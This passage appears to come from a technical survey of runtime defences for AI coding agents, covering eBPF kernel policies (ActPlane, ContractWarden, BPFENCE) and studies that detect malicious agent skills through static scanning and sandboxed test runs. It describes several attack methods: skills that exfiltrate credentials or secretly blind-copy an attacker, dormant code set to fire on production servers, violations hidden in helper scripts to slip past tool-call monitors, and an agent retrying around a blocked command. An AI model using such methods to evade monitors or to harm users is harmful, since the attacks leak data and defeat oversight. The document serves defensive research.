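  since write "**/*.js"
  because "Run npm test before committing."
```

A compiler turns the rules into compact tables, which ActPlane's eBPF programs read whenever a process starts, opens or deletes a file, or makes a connection. Each rule's explanation is stored outside the kernel, so when a rule matches, the kernel reports its number and a user-space program looks up the text.

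The first rule protects `run-41.csv`. When `rm` asks the kernel to remove the file, an eBPF program on an LSM hook finds that the process descends from `claude` and that the path matches, and it returns an error before anything happens. If both tools have a suitable rule, the outcome depends on how the agent goes about the deletion:

| Route | Prempti | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` in a tool call | Can deny the call | Refuses the deletion |
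| `cleanup.py`, which the agent wrote earlier | Receives only the command that starts the script | Refuses the deletion |
| A program that calls the storage provider directly | Receives only the command that starts the program | Can match the program or its connection, but not the deletion |

However, the rule covers only removal. An agent could also destroy the data by overwriting the file, so the directory needs a second rule for writes.

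ActPlane's `kill` would be the wrong choice here because it ends the process after the operation, when the file would already be gone. `kill` suits the second rule better because `git` has not yet committed anything when it starts. A third option, `notify`, sends the agent a message and lets the action proceed.

Letting an agent write its own rules is risky if a prompt injection has taken it over. ActPlane therefore lets the agent add restrictions for itself and its child processes, but not weaken the rules loaded before it started. Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for those earlier rules. The rules the agent adds are meant to catch honest mistakes.

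### Event order and data flow

The test rule depends on earlier events, which a single Falco rule cannot take into account. ActPlane counts a run of `npm test` only if it finishes with exit code 0, which usually means the tests passed. If the agent then edits a JavaScript file, it has to run the tests again.

ActPlane tracks data with labels, which pass between processes and files much as AgentLoupe's do. A process receives a label when it reads a file listed as a source in a rule, such as a secrets file. A rule can then block any process with that label from making network connections, even if the process got the label from another process or file and never read the secrets file itself.

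The labels apply to whole files and processes, not individual pieces of data, so if a program reads a secret and then writes an unrelated report, the report still receives the secret's label.

### A refusal the agent can understand

When the kernel refuses an operation, the program normally receives only the error "operation not permitted". An agent may mistake this for a technical fault and try another way, as Codex did when Sophos's software blocked `certutil`. ActPlane writes the rule's explanation to a file, and a hook in the agent program passes it to the model.

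Zheng and colleagues tested the effect with 38 rules from 15 repositories. For each rule, a Codex agent produced five simulated work sessions. Two obeyed the rule but came close to breaking it or appeared to break it. The other three broke it directly, through a script, or through an auxiliary file that looked harmless. In total, there were 76 compliant sessions and 114 violations. A different model wrote the enforcement rules without access to the sessions. The researchers then replayed each session and gave the tested agent up to five further steps to correct itself. A language model judged the outcome.

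| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions interrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane handled 75.8% of all sessions correctly, and 77.4% in a repeat of the test with another model. Its advantage came mainly from indirect violations. The three systems that check tool calls scored close to zero when the action was hidden in an auxiliary file. Prempti was not in the test, but it works much like the text-pattern system.

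The version without explanations detected almost as many violations as the full version, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% for the full version. This difference probably overstates the value of explaining a refusal. In the full collection of rules from which the researchers drew their sample, 66% of the clauses only notify the agent, and a notification without a message does nothing. These empty notifications would also explain why the version without explanations interrupted only one compliant session.

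The 18 interruptions affected nearly a quarter of the compliant sessions. The sessions were deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday work should be lower, but the researchers didn't measure it. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18. When the researchers showed the rule-writing model the violations it had missed and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 missed sessions correctly. They reran only those 28, so the result does not show whether the revised rules would interrupt more legitimate work.

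A second test used 361 office and system-administration tasks in which the agent was asked to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent did so in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of those 106 (74%), using rules that a model wrote from the task descriptions. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 unsafe cases it missed involved messages or file contents, and others took place inside a remote service. This test was easier than a prompt injection in one respect, because the task description often named the harmful action. A rule writer who knew only that the user wanted to free disk space would have less information about what to block.

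### Two measurements of ActPlane's cost

Zheng and colleagues report overheads ranging from 1.9%, for replaying 68 agent actions with 32 rules loaded, to 8.4%, for building the Linux kernel with up to 100 rules. They ran each test three times, and no rule fired in any of them. A refusal requires at least one more reply from the model, which they estimate takes 2 to 10 seconds.

In *ContractWarden*, a paper about their own rival system, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured much larger slowdowns from ActPlane. They ran programs that do little except open, read and close files. ActPlane slowed these programs by 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and by 137% to 179% on physical hardware. ContractWarden slowed them by 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on physical hardware.

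The two sets of results are compatible. In ActPlane's own measurements, a single rule raised the time to open a file from 0.58 to 1.24 microseconds. That more than doubles the time for the operation, but it would barely slow an agent that waits seconds for its model. The relative slowdown for a build or a search through a large repository falls between these two cases.

### ContractWarden's human-approved limits

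In ContractWarden, from the team that built Agent-Warden, a model may suggest "allow", "deny" or "no egress" for each listed file or directory, but a person has to confirm every choice. The task stays paused until the kernel has the rules in place, so no untrusted code runs before then. "No egress" lets a process read a file but then blocks its network access, and the restriction spreads to other processes through files and pipes.

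It also applies to connections that are already open. In a test by Cui and colleagues, ActPlane lacked this check, so a process could connect first, read a secret and then send it. That matters for agents, which keep a connection to their model open as they work.

ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests its developers designed. It protects only what the person lists, and a person can choose badly. "No egress" may also be too strict for many coding agents, because ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations. For example, an agent would lose access to its own cloud model if a command read a restricted file and returned the text to the agent through a pipe.

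### Events a kernel policy can stop

A kernel policy can block an action only at a hook that runs before the action takes effect. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, September 2026) describes BPFENCE, a policy language that separates events a policy can block from those it can only observe. An event on an LSM hook is controllable, so a policy can deny it or kill the process responsible. An event from a tracepoint or kprobe is only observable, so a policy can raise an alert but not prevent it.

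Some violations cannot be blocked because they occur when a required action doesn't happen. For example, a policy may require every open file to be closed within five seconds. BPFENCE's compiler accepts such a policy only if the response is an alert. It rejects any policy that calls for blocking something the kernel cannot block, so an administrator learns of the mistake before relying on the rule.

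Like ActPlane, BPFENCE can take earlier events into account. One of its policies kills a process that reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 on another machine and then tries to start a program. Each step is common in legitimate work. The sequence may indicate an intruder moving between machines, but a legitimate deployment script may also produce it.

Galletta compared BPFENCE with Falco and with Tetragon, another open-source security tool based on eBPF. Tetragon can block operations in the kernel, which Falco cannot, but each Tetragon condition looks only at the current event. Galletta rewrote two stock Falco rules and two example policies from Tetragon:

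| Original | What it does | BPFENCE version |
|---|---|---|
| Falco, "Read sensitive file untrusted" | Reports reads of credentials and keys by unexpected programs | Denies the read |
| Falco, "Write below binary directories" | Reports changes to system programs | Denies the write |
| Tetragon, `monitor-kernel-modules` | Logs the loading of kernel modules | Denies the loading |
| Tetragon, `sys_mount` | Logs every file-system mount | Denies mounts often used to escape containers |

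Each rewritten policy blocked a test attack and let a harmless program finish. Galletta also wrote versions that depend on history, such as one that denies access to credentials only after the process has started a shell. BPFENCE can express these policies, but one attack and one harmless program per policy are too few to show how often it would interrupt real work. Tetragon has two features that BPFENCE lacks, including a way to filter on the calling process's privileges.

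None of the tests involved an AI agent, and some of the policies would suit agents poorly. One policy denies all outgoing connections after a process has started a shell. That is reasonable for a web server, but a coding agent starts a shell for almost every command, so the policy would block ordinary package downloads.

Galletta correctly notes that a Falco rule can become a blocking policy with no change to its matching logic, but a false match then blocks a legitimate action. If "Read sensitive file untrusted" had been blocking reads, the false positives that Sysdig repeatedly had to remove from it would have stopped programs from opening files they needed.

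### When blocking is worth the interruption

The choice between an alert and a block depends on how often a rule is right and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of matches that are harmful, *H* the harm that a block prevents and an alert would not, and *C* the cost of interrupting a legitimate action. Blocking is worthwhile on average if:

```
q × H > (1 − q) × C
```

The hypothetical rule in the earlier discussion of false alarms was right once in 112 matches. Blocking every match would interrupt 111 legitimate actions for each harmful one. If each interruption took two minutes, blocking would be worthwhile only if stopping each harmful action prevented more than 222 minutes' worth of harm.

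Deleting the only copy of a month's experimental results would waste far more time than that, so `/data/results` is a good candidate for a block even if the rule is often wrong. If the bucket keeps old versions, *H* is only the few minutes it takes to restore a file, and an alert is probably enough. The same is true of most edits to source code under version control.

Explanations lower *C*, because an agent that knows why it was refused can often choose a permitted route without help. They are less suitable when an attacker controls the agent, because it may use them to look for a gap. Zheng and colleagues suggest killing the process in that case.

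A team can estimate *q* before blocking anything by running the rules in Prempti's monitor mode and checking the matches by hand. Sysdig's commercial product, AI Defense, also starts with alerts. According to Help Net Security's account of the company's claims, the product combines checks inside the agent program with kernel monitoring and can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it.

Holding an action for approval would suit the deletion of `run-41.csv`, because the user knows whether the file matters and can answer in seconds. Nobody is there to answer during an overnight run, so the administrator has to decide in advance whether the agent should skip the deletion and carry on, or wait until morning.

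## Malicious agent skills: static scanning compared with runtime observation

ActPlane stops an action when the agent is already following a harmful instruction. If the instruction came from an agent skill, a scanner may find it before anyone installs the skill. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that users download from public registries, usually without any security review, and its scripts run with the agent's permissions.

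### What a scanner can read

A skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, starts with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent loads the name and description when it starts, and may load the full instructions when the description matches its task. The skill's folder may also contain scripts and reference documents.

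A static scanner can examine every file in a skill. It can search scripts for commands that download and run code, look for paths to private keys and flag encoded text. Some scanners also ask a language model whether the instructions look harmful. But a static scanner has no information about the user's request, the files on the user's machine or the choices the model will make.

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill that organises files. A rule in one of its resource files selects `.json` files and sends them away "for review". The rule does nothing in a folder of holiday photos, but if the folder contains `auth.json`, it gives away the user's login details. Neither the rule nor the skill's instructions need to mention passwords, so a scanner may find nothing suspicious.

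Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model and the agent program running it. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same 91 tasks with malicious skills installed. With a minimal set of tools, the attack succeeded in 17 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 75 for Kimi K2.6. When Sonnet ran inside Claude Code, successful attacks rose to 33, but blocked attacks also rose, from 30 to 56, because far more attacks reached a point where the model had to respond to them. A test of one model and agent program is therefore weak evidence about another combination.

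### What static scanners catch

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a static scanner on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones. They made most of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real skills. The scanner looks for dangerous commands, unusual byte patterns, odd combinations of libraries and mismatches between a skill's description and its code. It also looks for code that reads sensitive data, transforms it and sends it over the network.

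It detected 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate varied greatly by type of attack. The table's last column adds what a system-call record could contain if the attack ran.

| Attack | Samples | Static detection | Possible runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside server | 28 | 93% | A file read, then a connection |
| Installing a backdoor that survives a restart | 11 | 64% | A write to a startup file |
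| Prompt injection in the instructions | 12 | 42% | Only the actions that follow from it |
| Downloading and running a remote script | 29 | 28% | A connection and a new process |
| Destroying files on the machine | 11 | 0% | The deletions |

The scanner missed every file-destruction attack because these attacks used the same functions as ordinary clean-up scripts. A rule against those functions would flag many harmless skills. The prompt injections that the scanner detected contained blocks of code. Some attack types had only 11 or 12 samples, so one more detection would change their detection rate by eight or nine percentage points. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the individual figures.

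Chen and colleagues also scanned the `SKILL.md` files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as those for penetration testing, which contain commands that look like attacks.

AgentTrap compares scanners. The strongest external scanner, which combines text patterns with a language model, flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks and 4 of 50 harmless ones. Cisco's static scanner flagged 26 malicious tasks. VirusTotal, which checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines, flagged none.

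Zhuang and colleagues conclude that scanning before installation is useful but incomplete. However, their own static reviewer, a language model with a prompt about likely skill attacks, flagged 80 of the 91 malicious tasks and only 2 of the harmless ones, so static analysis can achieve more than the 50 detections. But the same team wrote the reviewer's prompt and built 81 of the malicious tasks, so the reviewer might do worse on skills from other attackers.

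### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined static scanning with runtime observation in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the largest of these studies to use test runs. They collected every skill they could find in two public registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

| Step | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collect skills from the registries | 98,380 |
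| Scan their instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns | 4,287 |
| Run the candidates and look for signs of malicious behaviour | 762 |
| Review the logs and code by hand | 157 |

For the second step, the researchers matched scripts against text patterns and used GPT-5.2 to check the instructions. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in its own Docker container, which held decoy credentials. They invoked each skill three to five times with different inputs, some of which GPT-5.2 had written to suit the skill's description.

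A skill went to manual review if, for example, it sent a decoy credential to an outside server, contacted an undocumented domain, decoded a hidden program or unexpectedly used administrator rights. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 of these skills and called a skill malicious only if they agreed. Most of the 605 they did not confirm as malicious were harmless tools for security-related work, such as credential managers.

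The registries removed all 157 confirmed malicious skills. One publisher made 85 of them from a template, each impersonating a different brand, so the collection contains far fewer than 157 independent attacks.

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for the whole process in a test of 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. But they drew the malicious skills from those the process had already confirmed and the harmless ones from those its static scan had not flagged, so the test left out the hardest cases, such as a password manager that resembles a password-stealing skill.

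### Records an eBPF monitor could supply

The researchers recorded system calls with `strace`, file access with Linux's audit service, `auditd`, and network packets with `tcpdump`. (An appendix lists `inotify`, another Linux facility for watching files, instead of `auditd`.)

An eBPF monitor could supply the program starts, file accesses and connections that the first two recorded, but it could only partly replace the packet capture. Falco's `connect` events contain an address and a port, but capturing the packets themselves would require a separate eBPF program attached to the network. If the connection is encrypted, neither that program nor `tcpdump` can find a decoy key in the traffic. A uprobe on the encryption library, like AgentSight's, might capture the key before it is encrypted.

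*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a system that uses eBPF for this kind of test. It runs a skill in a sandbox, marks sensitive data, and uses the markers and the eBPF records to follow the data between files, processes and the agent's conversation. It detected 97% of the malicious skills in one benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 87% of a set of real malicious skills. Because SkillDetonate looks for the effects of an attack, rewording the malicious instructions is much less effective against it than against a static scanner.

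System-call records are more useful for detecting some malicious skills than others. Liu and colleagues found that 110 of the 157 malicious skills downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. System-call records capture the new processes and connections this creates. Another 16 overrode the agent's instructions without downloading code.

One email skill told the agent to blind-copy the attacker on every message and not tell the user. A kernel monitor would record a normal connection to the mail server. But anyone who read `SKILL.md` would notice the instruction, and a language model checking for such instructions would detect it. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the individual vulnerabilities in `SKILL.md` files and only 8.5% in executable code, so a scanner that examined only scripts would miss most of them.

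### Dormant code

A runtime monitor can record only the behaviour that a test triggers. One of the malicious skills, Stealth Ops, downloads a second program only when it has root access, the machine's name suggests a production server and the time is outside office hours. In a daytime test on a machine called `sandbox-12`, the download would not happen, so no monitor could record it. A static scanner could still find the code that checks these conditions.

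Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, to estimate how many malicious skills they had missed. They judged that 93.2% contained dormant malicious code, 4.9% were legitimate security tools and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If the sample is representative, about 3,930 of the unconfirmed candidates were malicious, counting dormant code and multi-session attacks. That would raise the share of malicious skills in the registries from 0.16% to around 4%.

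This higher estimate is uncertain because nobody observed the dormant code doing harm. The reviewers inferred its purpose from the files, and harmless tools can also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, so it is a minimum. The true share could be much higher, but this sample does not establish by how much.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a more careful way to report such results. A run counts as inconclusive if it never reaches the suspicious code, the agent refuses to use the skill, or time runs out. Each run also has its own decoy credentials, so if one turns up on an outside server, the researchers know which skill and which run leaked it.

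### Choosing a test for each skill

Longer runs would trigger some dormant code, but even hours of running may not create the conditions that other code needs. Lan and Xiao's Runtime Skill Audit tries to create those conditions. A language model reads the skill and a static scanner's findings, and lists the tools and sensitive files the skill might use. The system then writes a plausible request and prepares the sandbox to match it.

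For the file organiser, this would mean putting a fake `auth.json` in a folder and asking the agent to tidy up. The system records the agent's messages, tool calls, file accesses and network requests, and a language model judges the result.

Lan and Xiao tested the method and several static tools on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills for the agent OpenClaw:

| Method | Malicious skills detected | False alarms |
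|---|---|---|
| Semgrep with custom rules | 34% | 0% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% |

SkillScanner with a language model detected the most malicious skills, but only because it flagged almost everything. Runtime Skill Audit had the best balance between detection and false alarms, with 90% of its verdicts correct. It relies partly on stored knowledge about common attacks. Without that knowledge, its detection rate fell to 82% and its false alarm rate doubled to 16%.

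The 88% does not measure how well a kernel monitor would detect malicious skills. In one of the paper's examples, a skill that claimed to tidy up reports contained a script to send the agent's login file to an outside server if the text included words such as "archive". The agent read the script, recognised the danger and refused to run it. Runtime Skill Audit correctly labelled the skill malicious, but the evidence came from a model reading code, much as a static reviewer would. A system-call record would have contained little more than the agent opening some of the skill's files.

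In a second test, an attacker repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to make them look harmless. Two static tools detected all 20 original skills but none after one or two rounds of rewriting, while Runtime Skill Audit still detected 19 or 20. The test favoured Runtime Skill Audit because the attacker kept the versions that best evaded static tools. An attacker who could also test against Runtime Skill Audit might make the harmful behaviour depend on conditions that the audit's tasks rarely create.

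### One true alert in 58

Half of the skills in Lan and Xiao's main test were malicious, compared with 0.16% confirmed in the registries. With the precision formula from the discussion of false alarms, the share of alerts that would be true is:

```
0.0016 × 0.88 / (0.0016 × 0.88 + 0.9984 × 0.08) = 1.7%
```

Running the audit on all 98,380 skills would raise about 8,000 alerts, of which about 138 would concern the confirmed malicious skills. A reviewer would have to examine about 58 alerts to find each true one.

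If 4% of skills were malicious, as the sample of unconfirmed candidates implies, about 32% of the alerts would be true. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from four errors among 50 harmless skills, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. Such a small sample can be misleading. For example, the custom Semgrep rules raised no false alarms, so the formula gives them a precision of 100%, which nobody should expect across a whole registry.

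A detection rate from one benchmark may not apply to another set of skills. In *AgentTrap*, Cisco's static scanner flagged 29% of the malicious tasks. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which gave scanners only the `SKILL.md` file, it detected 6.4% of malicious skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) gave it complete skills and counted even one alert as a detection. The scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills in that test but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. The inputs, thresholds and attacks all differed, so none of these figures is the scanner's general detection rate.

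Scanning first would make the alerts from test runs much more useful. Of the 4,287 candidates that Liu and colleagues selected with static analysis, 3.7% were confirmed as malicious. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, an audit of only those candidates would raise about 470 alerts, 29% of them true. The share would probably be lower, because harmless skills that a scanner flags may also cause more false alarms in a test run. The test runs would also not catch any malicious skill that the scanner missed.

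### Does the combination detect more?

Truong-Le and colleagues tested the combination of static scanning and runtime observation more directly. They scanned each skill with a large collection of general malware rules, then ran it once in a Docker container for up to 300 seconds. A system of language models used different parts of this evidence to classify a set of 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

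| Evidence | Malicious skills detected, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Files, static findings and runtime evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

With static findings alone, the system was too cautious about flagging skills and missed almost two-thirds of the malicious ones. The rules may be the cause, since they were not written for agent skills. In a separate test, the collection's YARA rules raised more alerts on the average harmless skill than on the average malicious one. A model given so many doubtful matches may have learned little from them.

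Runtime evidence brought the largest improvement. Adding the static findings to that evidence let the system detect five more malicious skills with no extra false alarms. This supports combining the methods, but the difference is small. The researchers ran each skill only once, and another run could have produced different evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from system-call and network records. The runtime evidence included a report from Claude Opus 4.8, the agent that ran the skills, which was told to skip anything unsafe and explain why. The system therefore had another capable model's judgment as well as a record of what happened. A comparison without the agent's report would show how much the `strace` and `tcpdump` records added by themselves.

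One false alarm involved a research skill whose documentation included a command to download and run a vendor's installer. The skill also sent an API key to the service that had issued it. The runtime evidence was below the threshold for malware, and one finding in the final report was that the installation command was harmless, but the system still gave the skill a risk score of 92 out of 100.

The combined system detected 85% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the harmless ones. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, only about 1.6% of its alerts would be correct, almost the same as for Runtime Skill Audit. The candidates therefore still need to be narrowed down first, even when a system combines evidence about each skill.

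### One skill from scan to production rule

Liu and colleagues found a malicious copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill. The copy had 487 lines, three more than the original. The extra lines were instructions for the agent to run a script called `file_backup.py`, which silently uploaded the user's file to an outside server. Suppose a company's security team finds this copy in a registry and wants to know whether the company's agents can safely use it.

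The team starts with a static scan, which finds code in `file_backup.py` that sends data over the network. Comparing the skill with the original would also reveal the added lines. Neither finding proves theft, because a backup script may have a good reason to upload files, but the team can use the scan to decide what to test.

For the test run, the team prepares a presentation with a unique phrase in it, puts decoy credentials in the agent's home directory, and asks the agent to correct a slide. All outgoing traffic goes to a server the team controls. A general request such as "show me what this skill can do" might never lead the agent to the backup step.

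If the model follows the added instructions, the kernel's record shows `python3` running `file_backup.py`, opening the presentation and connecting to an outside address. The team's server receives the file containing the unique phrase. Together, the record and the received file confirm the upload and identify the script responsible, so the team rejects the copy and reports it to the registry. If the agent refuses to run the script, the result is inconclusive and the team still has to explain the static finding.

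The team then decides to install the original skill and draws on the investigation to write a rule for production. Bühler and colleagues distinguish obligations, such as following a skill's guidance, from prohibitions, such as never reading a private key. It may not be clear until the run ends whether an agent has met an obligation, but a single system call can show that it has broken a prohibition. Prohibitions therefore suit Falco, which checks one event at a time.

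AgentSpy applies fixed rules of this kind to an agent's system calls in a microVM. Its general rules, which don't depend on a particular skill, detected four of the five categories of skill attack in the researchers' test and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Fifty runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent, but the result is encouraging for general rules.

Suppose the static scan and test runs of the original PowerPoint skill show that it only reads and writes local files. The company can then prohibit its scripts from using the network. The condition for the Falco rule could be:

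```
evt.type = connect
and fd.type in (ipv4, ipv6)
and fd.net != "127.0.0.0/8"
and container.name = coding-agent
and (proc.cmdline contains "skills/pptx"
     or proc.cwd contains "skills/pptx")
```

The third line excludes connections within the container. The last two lines cover scripts the agent starts by their full path and scripts it starts from inside the skill's folder.

Because this rule does not mention `file_backup.py` or the attacker's server, it would also raise an alert if a later version of the skill contained an upload that stayed dormant during the test and first ran in production. A rule that matched only the attack seen in the test would miss that upload.

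The rule won't fire if the agent copies a script elsewhere and runs it from there, or if the agent's main program sends the presentation itself. The alert may also arrive after the file has been sent. If the presentations are confidential, the company should block connections to unapproved destinations and use the alert to find out which script tried to make one.

If the company builds the skill into the agent's container image, it should scan the image as well. An image scanner can look for passwords left in files by mistake and for known vulnerabilities in the installed software, including the libraries that the skill uses to edit presentations. The image scan doesn't replace the skill scan, because a general image scanner may treat `SKILL.md` as ordinary documentation. The image scan also can't cover a skill that the agent downloads after the container starts.

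Mounting the skill's folder as read-only helps ensure the agent uses the version the team tested. When the publisher releases an update, the team can compare it with the approved version and focus the next test run on the changes. For the malicious PowerPoint skill, that would have meant checking three lines and one new script.
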